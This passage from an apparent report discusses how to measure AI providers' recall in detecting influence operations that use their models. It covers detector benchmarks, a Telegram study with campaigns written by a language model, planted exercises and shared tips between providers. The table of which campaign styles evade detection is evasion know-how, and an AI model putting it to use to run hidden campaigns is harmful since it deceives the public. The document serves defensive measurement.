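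The best version of the new method, which used reposts, reached a median F1 of 0.62. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), an earlier comparison on the same campaigns, had a best median of 0.39. The two tests weren't identical, and the new method had an advantage because it was given the number of campaign accounts to look for.

The loosest definitions of coincidence also recovered the campaigns best, which suggests that these operators weren't trying to hide in normal posting patterns. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that accounts that hid better may be missing from the data because Twitter never caught them. Differences in how researchers collected the innocent accounts could also explain this result.

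### Planted operations

A tester who creates the operations knows exactly what there is to find. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted fictional campaigns into an archive of posts from 195 real Telegram channels about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote the campaign's messages and, as cover, ten ordinary posts a day for each channel.

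The results below are the chance that a detector ranks a campaign channel above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Signal | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied posts | 0.36–0.53 when each channel paraphrased |
| Synchronised posting | 0.95–0.97 when posts came within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they were spread over six hours |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day, with vague claims |

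The last figure looks good, but the detector ranked channels poorly in the quiet campaigns. On average, one or none of the ten channels it rated most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Catching 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign meant also flagging about 17% of the genuine ones. These false alarms were spread unevenly, which a single false-alarm rate would not show. They included 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and none of the Israeli ones, although there were only eight Israeli channels.

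Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where every detector did badly. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, so the whole platform looked coordinated. Simulations such as *IO Factory* (2026), which models complete influence campaigns, are more useful for designing scenarios than for supplying innocent traffic.

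An AI provider could run a planted exercise on its live service. An independent team would open accounts, run several fictional operations through them for a few months, and give an auditor a sealed list of the accounts and start dates. The provider's investigators would know that exercises happen but not when. The auditor would record how many operations the investigators found, how many accounts they found in each, and how long it took.

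If investigators caught 8 of 20 planted operations, recall would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. The interval is wide, but this estimate would be much better evidence than another 20 case studies. It would apply only to the kinds of operation the team planted, so copying published cases would bring back the original bias. Half of the operations could instead come from people who haven't read the reports and have a budget, a goal and a reason to stay hidden.

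The main practical difficulty with a planted exercise is deciding what to do with the output. Publishing fake news to test a provider would be wrong, but if nothing appears online, investigators who look for it may conclude that the account is harmless. Using private websites and invented organisations would solve only part of this problem, so the exercise may slightly underestimate recall.

### Cases from outsiders and other providers

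Operations that outsiders discover can be used to test a provider's detector if the provider hasn't learned from them. The provider would save a fixed copy of its detector, and the outsiders would give their cases to an auditor before publishing them. Trend Micro's "Quantum Patriot" operator would have been a good test case for Google because his scripts named Gemini. These tests still over-represent operations that outsiders can see, so they complement planted exercises but don't replace them.

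Another provider's bans are a third source of test cases. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to an account. Before acting on such a tip, Anthropic could record whether its own systems had already flagged the account, so that each tip would also test its detector. Suppose one provider shares details of 30 banned actors, and a second provider finds that 18 of them also used its model. If the second provider had already flagged 9 of those 18, its recall for that group would be 50%.

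The companies already have a possible channel for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about threats. Matching would miss actors who use different details with each company, and two providers that rely on similar signals will tend to miss the same operations. Both problems would make recall look too high.

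### Figures that a report could add

A few extra numbers would make recall much easier to estimate, though each has drawbacks that a provider could fairly point out.

| Figure | What readers could estimate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each cluster, and how many the automated systems had already flagged | Recall of the automated systems within known operations | The cluster may be incomplete |
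| Number of cases from each type of lead | How much the provider depends on tips | Operators learn which methods find them |
| Dates of first known activity and of the ban | Time to detection for caught operations | The first date is often uncertain |
| Operations outsiders found that used the model, and how many the provider already knew about | Recall, by capture-recapture | Outsiders find the more visible operations |
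| Accounts in a random audit, abusive ones found, and how many were already flagged | Recall for accounts | Staff would have to read innocent customers' conversations |
| Planted operations, and how many investigators caught | Recall for the planted kinds | A low score could encourage operators |

The objection about leads is weak if a provider publishes yearly totals for broad categories such as "automated flag" and "outside tip", because an operator can do little with the knowledge that a third of cases began with a tip. The worry about encouraging operators is more reasonable, but a provider could delay publishing the results until it has fixed the worst gaps. Privacy is the hardest problem, because a useful audit would have to include a very large number of innocent people.

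The comparison with outsiders' discoveries would probably be the easiest to start with. A provider could report, for example, that outsiders had found 12 operations that used its model during the year and that it had already banned 5 of them. It could compile both numbers from its own records, and publishing them would reveal nothing about its methods.
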